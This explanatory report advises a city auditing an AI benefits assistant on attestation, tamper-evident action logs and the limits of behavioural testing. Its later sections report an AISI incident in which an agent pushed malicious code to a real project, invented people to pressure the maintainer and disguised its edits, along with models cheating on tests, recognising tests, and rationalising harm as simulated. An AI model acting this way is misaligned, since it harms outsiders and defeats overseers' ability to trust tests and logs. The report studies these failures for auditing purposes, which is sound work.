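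Three days before, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive US government systems to speed up the same move. Outside experts disagree about which algorithms are affected. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including the 256-bit elliptic curves used in many short signatures, but it did not list RSA, an older method. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. A buyer can't settle this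 from public information and should plan for both being affected.

If someone can work out a secret key from the matching public key, they can forge signatures. A forger with a chip maker's key could attest to a TEE that doesn't exist. With a log operator's key, they could show one user a different log from everyone else's. Old records would become unreliable too, because nobody could tell a genuine old signature from a backdated forgery.

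Hashes are less vulnerable and are not on the NSA's list, which covers signatures, certificates and the exchange of encryption keys. If the city gives an independent party the root hash of its March records now, that party can still use it later to check whether anyone has altered them. The city can also have the records signed again with a post-quantum method while the old signatures are still credible.

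The new signatures are larger. ML-DSA-87, the version the NSA requires for the most sensitive systems, produces signatures of 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a signature on a 256-bit curve. A million attested answers would need 4.6 gigabytes of signatures instead of 64 megabytes, which is still cheap to store.

Replacing the old keys is harder. Valsorda points out that a system is secure only when it no longer accepts any vulnerable key. A gateway that accepts both old and new keys can still accept a forgery made with an old one. Some attestation keys are also built into chips, so a server that can sign only with an old method may need a new processor. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to identify which of their equipment they can't update.

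Encryption is the more urgent problem for residents' privacy. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If someone recorded a resident's question on its way to a TEE, new keys won't protect that recording.

Proof systems need the same review. NanoZK relies on a mathematical problem that quantum computers could solve. The prototype by Liang and colleagues uses pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list, though they designed the protocol so that another method could replace the pairings. The fast protocol from Anchuri and colleagues commits to its records with hash trees, so its commitments are less exposed to quantum attacks.

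The new standards may eventually need replacing too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system was using. Otto reports that further research by Anthropic, released days before the joint statement, left the company somewhat less confident that the mathematics behind the new standards themselves will hold up in the long term, although it found no practical way to break them. The city's contract should therefore require the company to be able to replace its signature method, whichever one it uses now.

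### Choosing a method

Attestation is the most realistic way today to support the claim that version 3.2 wrote every answer in March. It is fast enough to cover every answer, keeps the weights secret and can protect residents' questions. A full zero-knowledge proof gives stronger evidence but is practical only for a handful of important decisions. The fast protocol is worth considering if the company is willing to reveal parts of its model.

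| Method | What it assures | Measured cost | Remaining trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | Approved software is running; also which model wrote an answer, if the TEE signs the hashes of both | About 10% slower on the same cores in one prototype | The chip maker, the physical security of the servers, and whoever inspects the software |
| Attestable audit | A particular model got a particular score on a particular test | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens without a GPU, against $0.12 on an ordinary one | The same, and the quality of the test |
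| Full zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | About 15 minutes per inference for up to 13 billion weights | The cryptography, and whoever matched the commitment to the advertised model |
| Layer-by-layer proof | The same, if the verifier checks every layer | 94 seconds for one layer of a very small model | The same |
| Fast sampled proof | The server did not use a substantially different model | Milliseconds | The same, and the assumption that nobody finds a better forgery |
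| Two competing servers | Which of two conflicting answers is correct | At least twice the normal computing | At least one honest server, and whoever matched the commitment to the advertised model |

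## How to record what a system did

The benefits company also claims that in March its assistant submitted no form without the resident's prior approval. To check this, the city's auditor needs an action log, which records each thing the assistant did. Knowing that version 3.2 was running isn't enough, because the same model can submit one form with approval and the next without it.

### What an entry must contain

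A useful entry lets someone who wasn't there test the action against the policy. For one housing form, it might hold the following.

| Field | Example | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Assistant 3.2, form tool 1.7, approval step 2.0 | Which system acted, and under which controls |
| Action and arguments | Submitted housing form for resident 207, income 14,200 | What the form contained |
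| Authorisation | Approval A-31, by resident 207, for these contents | Whether anyone agreed to this form |
| Times | Approved 09:14:02, submitted 09:15:40 | Whether the approval came first |
| Linking identifier | F-31 | Which entries in the city's records concern the same form |

An action's arguments are the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email or the income on a form. If the log held only "resident approved" and "form submitted", the assistant could change the income between the two steps and nobody would know. The recorded versions should cover both the model and the controls around it, as Zhao recommends, because a company can weaken its approval step without changing the model.

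A complete log entry can still mislead if the surrounding events are missing from the log. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees only the final action can't tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. If the approval step refused a form twice and the assistant then found another route, the log should include all three attempts.

### A chain of four entries

A company that keeps its own log can edit it. Hash chaining makes edits easier to detect by putting each entry's fingerprint into the next entry. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the software computes each fingerprint from the previous entry's fingerprint, a sequence number and the entry's contents in a fixed format. The format matters because even an extra space would change the fingerprint.

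Here is a chain of four entries. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters; real ones under SHA-256 have 64.

| No. | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resident 207 approves form F-31 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Assistant submits F-31 | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | Assistant submits F-32, no approval | 7be0 | 19d5 |
| 4 | Resident 118 approves form F-33 | 19d5 | c3f8 |

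Suppose someone at the company changes entry 3 to "Assistant submits F-32, approved". When the auditor recomputes the entry's fingerprint, she gets 5e27, which doesn't match the stored 19d5. If he also replaces the stored fingerprint, entry 4 still contains the old one, so he has to update entry 4 too, which changes its fingerprint to 80b2.

The chain is now consistent again, and an auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong. Recomputing a chain takes very little time, even with thousands of entries. The edit shows only if someone outside the company kept a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. If the city received "4 entries, c3f8" that evening, it can see that the chain now ends in 80b2 instead.

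Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because the company doesn't have to recompute anything. If it removes entries 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted biology, notes that the start of any valid chain is itself a valid chain. Without a checkpoint, a log with its ending cut off looks the same as a shorter log. Including a secret key in the calculation helps against an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key, but not against the company, which has it.

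A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the company sends one every midnight, it can rewrite the day's log until then. Checkpoints are tiny, so the city can ask for them hourly, or the company can send them to a public timestamping service. Who holds the checkpoints matters because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log under the operator's control still leaves the auditor trusting the operator.

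Now suppose the assistant submitted a fifth form, F-34, and the software never logged it. All four fingerprints would still be correct, and the checkpoint would still match. More frequent checkpoints or better signatures would not reveal the missing entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, lists completeness among the things it does not try to provide. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, promises that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. But its log records the system's own decisions, so the promise can't cover an action that never reached the system.

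### What agents' own logs leave out

The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such logs are as evidence. They added a hash chain to one coding agent's log and then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the hash chain still verified in all 28.

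A log can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sent three at once, the harness rejected the message, prompted the model for a single request, and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked requests that the model had made. Nothing in these logs was false, but a reader could not tell from them that anything was missing.

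Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 logs in one place. One AI examiner detected 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals, while another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Human readers, by majority vote of three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The researchers then kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with every program the agent started and every file it changed. A script compared the ledger with the log, counting entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the log as inventions or alterations. The comparison exposed all 28 false logs that had passed the chain's check. On 84 later runs, with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false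 alarms.

The results of an earlier test were less clear-cut. The ledger detected 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions the team had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms had one harmless cause, which the team then added to its exceptions. Operators who adopt the method should expect to spend some time on similar adjustments. The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes.

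Recording effects as well as messages can help reveal false results. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the message log received it, so the log contained the same false result the model saw. But the computer had separately recorded that the test program ended in failure, and this record exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

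Few agents keep a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Dai and colleagues used a language model to assess the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept such a record. A second model from another company also found none.

### Three conditions for agents

Zhao draws three conditions from such problems. An auditor can call a claim about an agent's actions "supported" only if all three are met, and each has a counterpart in established auditing.

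The first is coverage, which requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. In the hospital example, the mail server's log provided it. Company auditors do something similar when they start from a bank's confirmation and look for the matching entry in the client's books. There is no outside record to check an agent's log against unless somebody sets one up. For the benefits assistant, that record can be the benefits office's list of the forms it received.

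The second condition is that each authorisation must be tied to the action's arguments. If the policy requires a person to approve each form and its contents, an independent record has to show that approval. If only the company's software records approvals, its log can look the same whether or not the resident approved an income of 14,200. Like the hospital service's log, it then can't support the claim. The city's sign-in page should therefore show the resident the finished form and store its hash with her approval. The auditor can then compare that hash with the hash of the form the benefits office received.

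The third condition is that the auditor checks completeness separately from integrity. A valid chain and a matching checkpoint establish integrity, but both checks would also pass if F-34 had never been logged.

Meeting all three conditions is not always enough. For example, a list of forms the benefits office received will not include forms that the assistant sent elsewhere.

### One claim in five states of evidence

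Zhao applies the conditions to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Its policy P-7, version 3, is more exact and requires a grant for every email with an attachment to an outside address. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The audit covers 1–31 March 2026.

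The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment. Zhao varies which of these records the auditor has.

In state A she has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address. The configuration does not record what the agent did in March, so she cannot tell whether the claim is true.

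In state B, all three records of one email agree. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the sending at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash are the same in all three records. This email met the policy, but the claim about March isn't supported until the auditor has matched every other delivery in the same way.

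State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log shows that someone clicked a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, and the gateway confirms delivery. The server's log is complete for the period but has no grant for this email. The email therefore broke the policy and contradicts the March claim, however well the firm handled the rest. The user may well have wanted to send the email, and the missing grant doesn't decide who is legally responsible.

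In State D, the agent's log records no grant for another email and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. A person may have approved the email and the proof may have been lost, so the verdict is undecidable.

In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken chain, and it lists three emails with attachments. The gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The fourth has no grant, which would contradict the claim if the agent had sent it. But people also use that account, so its sender is unknown and the verdict for it is undecidable. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could have reached a verdict.

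The five states together leave the March claim contradicted, only because of the press email. They also show four repairs the firm could make: putting the linking identifier on every email, having the gateway record the sender, giving an outside party a checkpoint, and having the gateway refuse any email without a grant. The last repair would have stopped the press email.

Zhao doubts that a person should approve every email individually, because people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. One grant can cover several documents for one recipient, which is just as easy to check and means less work for the approver.

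### Article 12 and the draft standards

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and oversee its operation. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. The article specifies which fields to log only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. These systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

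Article 12 therefore guarantees that a log exists, but not that it can settle a particular claim. A provider could comply with a log that only its own software writes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared by people and AI, even a full log of inputs, outputs and tool requests does not meet the article's requirements. Many failures in such work come from confusion about who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody carries out. The article's wording allows this reading because it names the purposes of logging instead of the fields to record.

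Several drafts available by September 2026 go further. The most detailed comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) requires logs to be tamper-evident and sets a minimum for their contents:

- the agent's identity
- the person or system it acts for
- the tool or resource it uses
- the action requested and the decision on it
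- the time and a linking identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, and its cause

The draft also settles the question behind state C by counting a click in the agent's own interface as authorisation only if an authorisation server ties it to a grant.

The biggest omission from the draft's minimum list is the action's arguments. A log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent asked to send an email and got permission, without recording the recipient. The list also omits model and tool versions. The draft leaves the policy and the criteria for compliance to each operator. It recommends comparing events across agents, tools and services, but doesn't require a record that the agent's operator can't write to. The draft is unfinished and not legally binding.

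Individual engineers have proposed additions. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, addresses the missing arguments by pairing a signed record of the exact request the server authorised with a hash of the request the system later recorded as sent. If the two differ, something changed after approval. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, specifies a common log format with mandatory fields and a hash chain. Its optional signatures use elliptic curves, so they would need replacing given the December warnings about cryptography.

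OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, partly fills the same gap. According to Zhao, OWASP (2025) advises operators, in its list of the ten main risks for agents, to log arguments such as an email's recipient. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines points in an agent's software where an operator can attach its own controls. An operator could use these points to check a grant before an action takes effect, but a control inside the agent's software is not an independent record.

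The American standards agency NIST has so far published little on how to record what a system did. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides NIST's draft templates for describing datasets and models, but leaves whole systems to future work because documentation practice there is less mature. The templates therefore have no defined place to describe an approval step or say who or what writes a log, which is what a buyer of an agent most needs to know. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is about testing.

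### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping a second record. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the outside ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked. As the team stored it, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. If each benefits application produces 100 kilobytes of log and the assistant handles 1,000 a day, the company's log grows by about 37 gigabytes a year. A full ledger would add between 39 and 101 gigabytes, which would fit on a single cheap disk. A second record that holds only the submitted forms and approvals would be smaller still.

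Privacy is harder, because a log detailed enough to check also contains information about every resident who used the service, and a second record doubles the number of places that information can leak from. Zhao advises that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. To check approvals, the benefits office needs the form's number, time and hash, but not the conversation that led to the form.

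A log can also hold the hash of a sensitive value in place of the value, as *Mandato* does. The company can reveal the value later, and the auditor can check that it matches the hash. A plain hash protects an income figure poorly, since anyone can hash every likely income and look for a match. The company should hash the figure together with a long random number and store that number separately from the log. Once the company deletes the figure and the random number, nobody can recover the income from the log.

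Keeping records for only a short time limits the damage from a leak, but deleting entries from a chain would normally break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by keeping personal details in encrypted fields outside the fingerprint calculation. After the retention period, the system erases those fields and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, and the log still shows that a decision took place and what the outcome was.

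Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Under the AI Act, an organisation using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. If a resident disputes an application after eight months, the proof of her approval may be gone, and the dispute could then not be decided. The city should keep approvals and form hashes for as long as residents can appeal, but it can delete the conversations much sooner.

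Providers can reasonably object that a full record of the messages between a harness and its model reveals the company's standing instructions and the design of its tools, which competitors would like to see. For many claims, though, the auditor doesn't need any of this. For example, an auditor can check whether the assistant submitted an unapproved form by comparing the benefits office's list with the city's approvals, and neither reveals how the assistant works.

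When the auditor does need the company's log, perhaps to find out why F-32 went through, the company can open only the entries that concern F-32. It encrypts all entries and gives the city a checkpoint every night. The city checks the opened entries against the checkpoint, so the company can't alter them in its favour after the dispute begins. *Agent Flight Recorder* is designed for this kind of disclosure, one event at a time. Alternatively, an auditor under a duty of confidentiality can read the whole log and look for related failures, but the city then has to trust her account of what she found.

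A sealed log is useful only if the company opens it. If the company refuses or has lost the key, the auditor can see that entries exist but not what they contain. The contract should require the company to open relevant entries within a set time and state who bears the loss if it can't.

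## What behavioural tests can and cannot show

The benefits company's logs can show what its assistant did in March. To predict what it will do in June, the city's auditor has to test it. A test gives her behavioural evidence, which comes only from a system's inputs and outputs, so anyone who can use the service can collect it.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose she worries most that the assistant will tell one resident another resident's income. She runs 3,000 test conversations and it doesn't happen once. She can't report that it never happens, but she can work out how often it could still happen.

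If the assistant fails at random in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. She looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

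Suppose an assistant is tested in 3,000 conversations and never discloses information it should withhold. By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, a test of this size would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may well be zero, but if the assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day, the test can't rule out 50 disclosures a day.

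| Clean trials | Upper bound | Failures a day in 50,000 conversations | Marking time for two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 5,000 hours |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 | 25,000 hours |

The marking times are again based on five minutes per adviser for each conversation. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 if there is one failure and about 6.3 if there are two.

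A company has to report every test run, not just the ones with good results. If a system's true failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 trials will find no failures about one time in twenty. A company that repeats the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one result with no failures, which it could then publish without the others.

The auditor can now write a bounded claim: "Version 3.2, with its filters and standing instructions as of 1 March, discloses another resident's details in at most 0.1% of conversations like those in the city's February sample (95% upper bound, based on no failures in 3,000 trials)."

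### What breaks the inference

The formula uses the number of independent trials. If the 3,000 conversations are 300 questions asked ten times each, and the assistant's failures depend mostly on the question, she has closer to 300 trials and a bound closer to 1%.

An even more important limit is that the result covers only conversations "like those in the city's February sample". Suppose 2% of residents write in a way the sample didn't include, perhaps mixing two languages, and the assistant fails in 10% of those conversations. It would then fail 100 times a day, and the test could still show no failures. Drawing test cases at random from real conversations helps, but it can't cover situations that haven't arisen yet.

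Testers also have to notice the failures. Marking by hand is so slow that most testers use another model as the grader. If the grader misses 40% of failures, 3,000 trials count as only 1,800, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.17%, or 83 failures a day. The auditor can estimate the miss rate by adding known failures to the transcripts being graded. She also needs to know that the grader saw every transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff found only while collecting files for an outside reviewer. A wider search of 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, found no others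 as serious.

The system under test can also distort its score by cheating. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a set of its own cybersecurity tests, it found that every model had tried to cheat in some of them. If a cheat works and nobody notices, it counts as a success at the task.

The bound on the failure rate applies only to the version the auditor tested, so the auditor has to start the tests again after any update to the model or its filters. An attestation of the weights would reveal a new model, but it would reveal a changed filter only if it covered the filters too. Rerunning 300 conversations after each update is practical, but it will reliably catch only failures that occur in more than about 1% of conversations.

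All of these problems have partial remedies, but a model that recognises the test is harder to deal with. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, more trials tighten the bound on its behaviour in tests but provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Events at AISI in the summer of 2026 show how much harder this can make it to interpret a result.

### The incident of July 2026

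AISI tests how well AI agents can attack computer networks by giving them a challenge, such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such exercise, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see what the models could do.

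On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, apparently to solve the challenge. It had invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

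AISI eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The 21% rate (nine out of 43) is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this for a customer. The filters were off, and nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, although the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its fake accounts, which later agents found and used.

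The clean runs are even less informative. The other five models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs, an average of about nine each. After nine clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on a model's rate of unsanctioned action is 28%, so a model with that record could be as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5.

### The October replays

AISI then recreated the situation without an internet connection. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of experiments.

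The first test used the original transcript. When an agent's transcript grows too long for the model to read at once, its software replaces the older part with a summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The team then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating replies from the outside world, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

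With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would do real harm. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question, and was clear in just three of the models when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

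Mythos 5 often justified itself by saying that the maintainer was part of the simulation. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have one too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model. All of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which let the model carry on. The team inferred motivated reasoning from this pattern, but could not test where the pattern came from without details of the training.

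A buyer learns more by testing an AI system on the job itself than by asking it how it would behave. If the city asked the benefits assistant whether it would ever submit a form without approval, the assistant would no doubt say no, but that answer is weak evidence of what it would do on the fortieth step of a difficult application.

The second set of experiments tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity challenges. The team recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when a model did not try, the reason.

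| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
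| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom, for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, don't establish restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail, so it might try in an easier setting. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the team asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how far the newer models have better values and how far they are better at spotting a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

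Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' replies were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. The four incidents in Anthropic's own tests support this advice. In each, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

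These experiments cover only cybersecurity challenges. They also rely heavily on the reasoning the models write before they act, which may not match the underlying computation.

### The argument that no test can prove absence

If models can recognise tests, there may be things about them that no test could establish. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this about hidden objectives, which are aims that a model pursues without revealing them.

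1. Laws and guidelines now ask developers for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives.
2. A behavioural test records only what the model outputs under test conditions.
3. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it can leave the same record as a model that never had one.
4. A record that both models would leave can't show a verifier which of the two she has.
5. So no behavioural record, however long, can establish that a hidden objective is absent.

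The argument is valid, and the rule of three does not get around it, because the trials give no evidence about conversations in which the model would behave differently. The third premise is the most doubtful. It holds for a model that recognises every test and never slips. If a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and such a model would certainly pass her test, a pass leaves the figure at 10%. If such a model would slip half the time, a pass lowers the figure to about 5%. Passing more tests lowers it further, but more slowly than if the tests were independent, because a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise the next.

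The more often a model fails to detect that it is being tested, the more a clean record counts as evidence of good behaviour. Mythos 5 rarely detected tests of its conduct, and ordinary testing exposed how it behaved. If a model nearly always detects tests, a clean record shows almost nothing about how it behaves outside them.

The first premise is also open to question because much of the evidence for it is Seth and Sankarapu's reading of the laws. They call an assurance fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. They sort claims by the kind of evidence needed to support them. One kind is internal evidence, which comes from a model's weights or the activity inside it.

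| Type of claim | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness to specified inputs | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| No hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| No deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The table has no row for claims that a model lacks a capability, such as a developer's report that its model can't help build a weapon. One success is enough to prove that a model can do something, but even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Elsewhere Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence that a model lacks a narrow capability, but not that it lacks a catastrophic one, and they don't say how to distinguish the two.

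Seth and Sankarapu anticipate the objection that aviation regulators manage well enough with tests and probabilities. They answer that an aircraft operates within limits set by physics, and engineers know most of the ways it can fail. A second objection is that a buyer can build safeguards that hold whatever the model's objectives are. For example, if a city's server refuses every form without an approval, an AI assistant's objectives matter much less to the risk of an unapproved form getting through. Seth and Sankarapu accept this but point out that some laws concern the model itself.

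### How much of the audit gap is judgement?

The audit gap is the difference between the access needed to verify a rule's claims and the access verifiers have. Seth and Sankarapu rank access on five levels: using the model, reading documentation about it, seeing some of its internal activity, having its weights and training data, and inspecting it with the powers of a state. They grade 21 laws, guidelines and company policies green if verifiers can routinely check the claims, amber if they could with special arrangements, and red if the necessary access is not in use.

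Sixteen of the 21 are rated amber and three are rated red: the articles of the EU AI Act on high-risk systems, California's SB-53 on frontier AI, and SB-1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed. A United Nations resolution has no grade. Only Singapore's guidance, with its testing kit AI Verify, is partly green, because most of its claims are about things a test can measure.

The grades are less objective than the colours suggest. Seth and Sankarapu's formal rule compares the access verifiers have with the access that an instrument's *accepted evidence* assumes. Eight of the amber instruments, including the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, accept purely behavioural evidence. Verifiers have behavioural access, so the rule as written would make all eight green. The worked example for SB-53 shows that they applied a different test, colouring it red because its claims can't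 be checked from the evidence it accepts. That test is reasonable, but its result depends on what the grader takes each law to claim.

According to the paper, SB-53 requires developers to report their assessment of catastrophic risks and give prompt notice of serious incidents. The paper describes the demand for proof that a system has no hidden objectives as an implicit technical assumption of the law. Another reader could take the law to require an honest report of an uncertain assessment, which is much easier to verify.

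There are smaller inconsistencies. SB-53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, have the same access code, but one is rated red and the other amber. The text refers to four red rows, but the table has three. Only four of the 21 instruments were checked against the original legal text, and the rest were checked through secondary sources.

Seth and Sankarapu tested how sensitive their result is by moving five disputed amber rows to green for the claims that a test can settle. The overall finding survived, but it had to, because an instrument shows a gap if it makes even one claim that tests cannot settle, and they had left the claims about hidden objectives in place. They never varied the judgement that matters most, which is whether these instruments make claims about hidden objectives. The matrix is useful as a list of places to look for a mismatch,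 but it would be unwise to quote it as a measurement of how many laws have one.

### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's outputs can't answer the question, a verifier can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers have had some success with this.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, a blind auditing game in which one group gave a model a hidden objective and separate teams tried to discover it. Teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity, did much better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the training data, so the result doesn't isolate what the tools contributed.

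*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made by training two copies of a model together. One copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must contain. On a benchmark that asks automated auditors to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, auditors with this tool beat those without it, and could succeed even without the training data. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test, but its output, including its written reasoning, didn't mention this. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction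 rather than truth, a description can sound plausible and be wrong. The team checked its main findings by other methods.

A simpler tool is the linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results into a score. Researchers choose the weights using examples they have already labelled as honest or deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu report figures from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of honest answers, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones.

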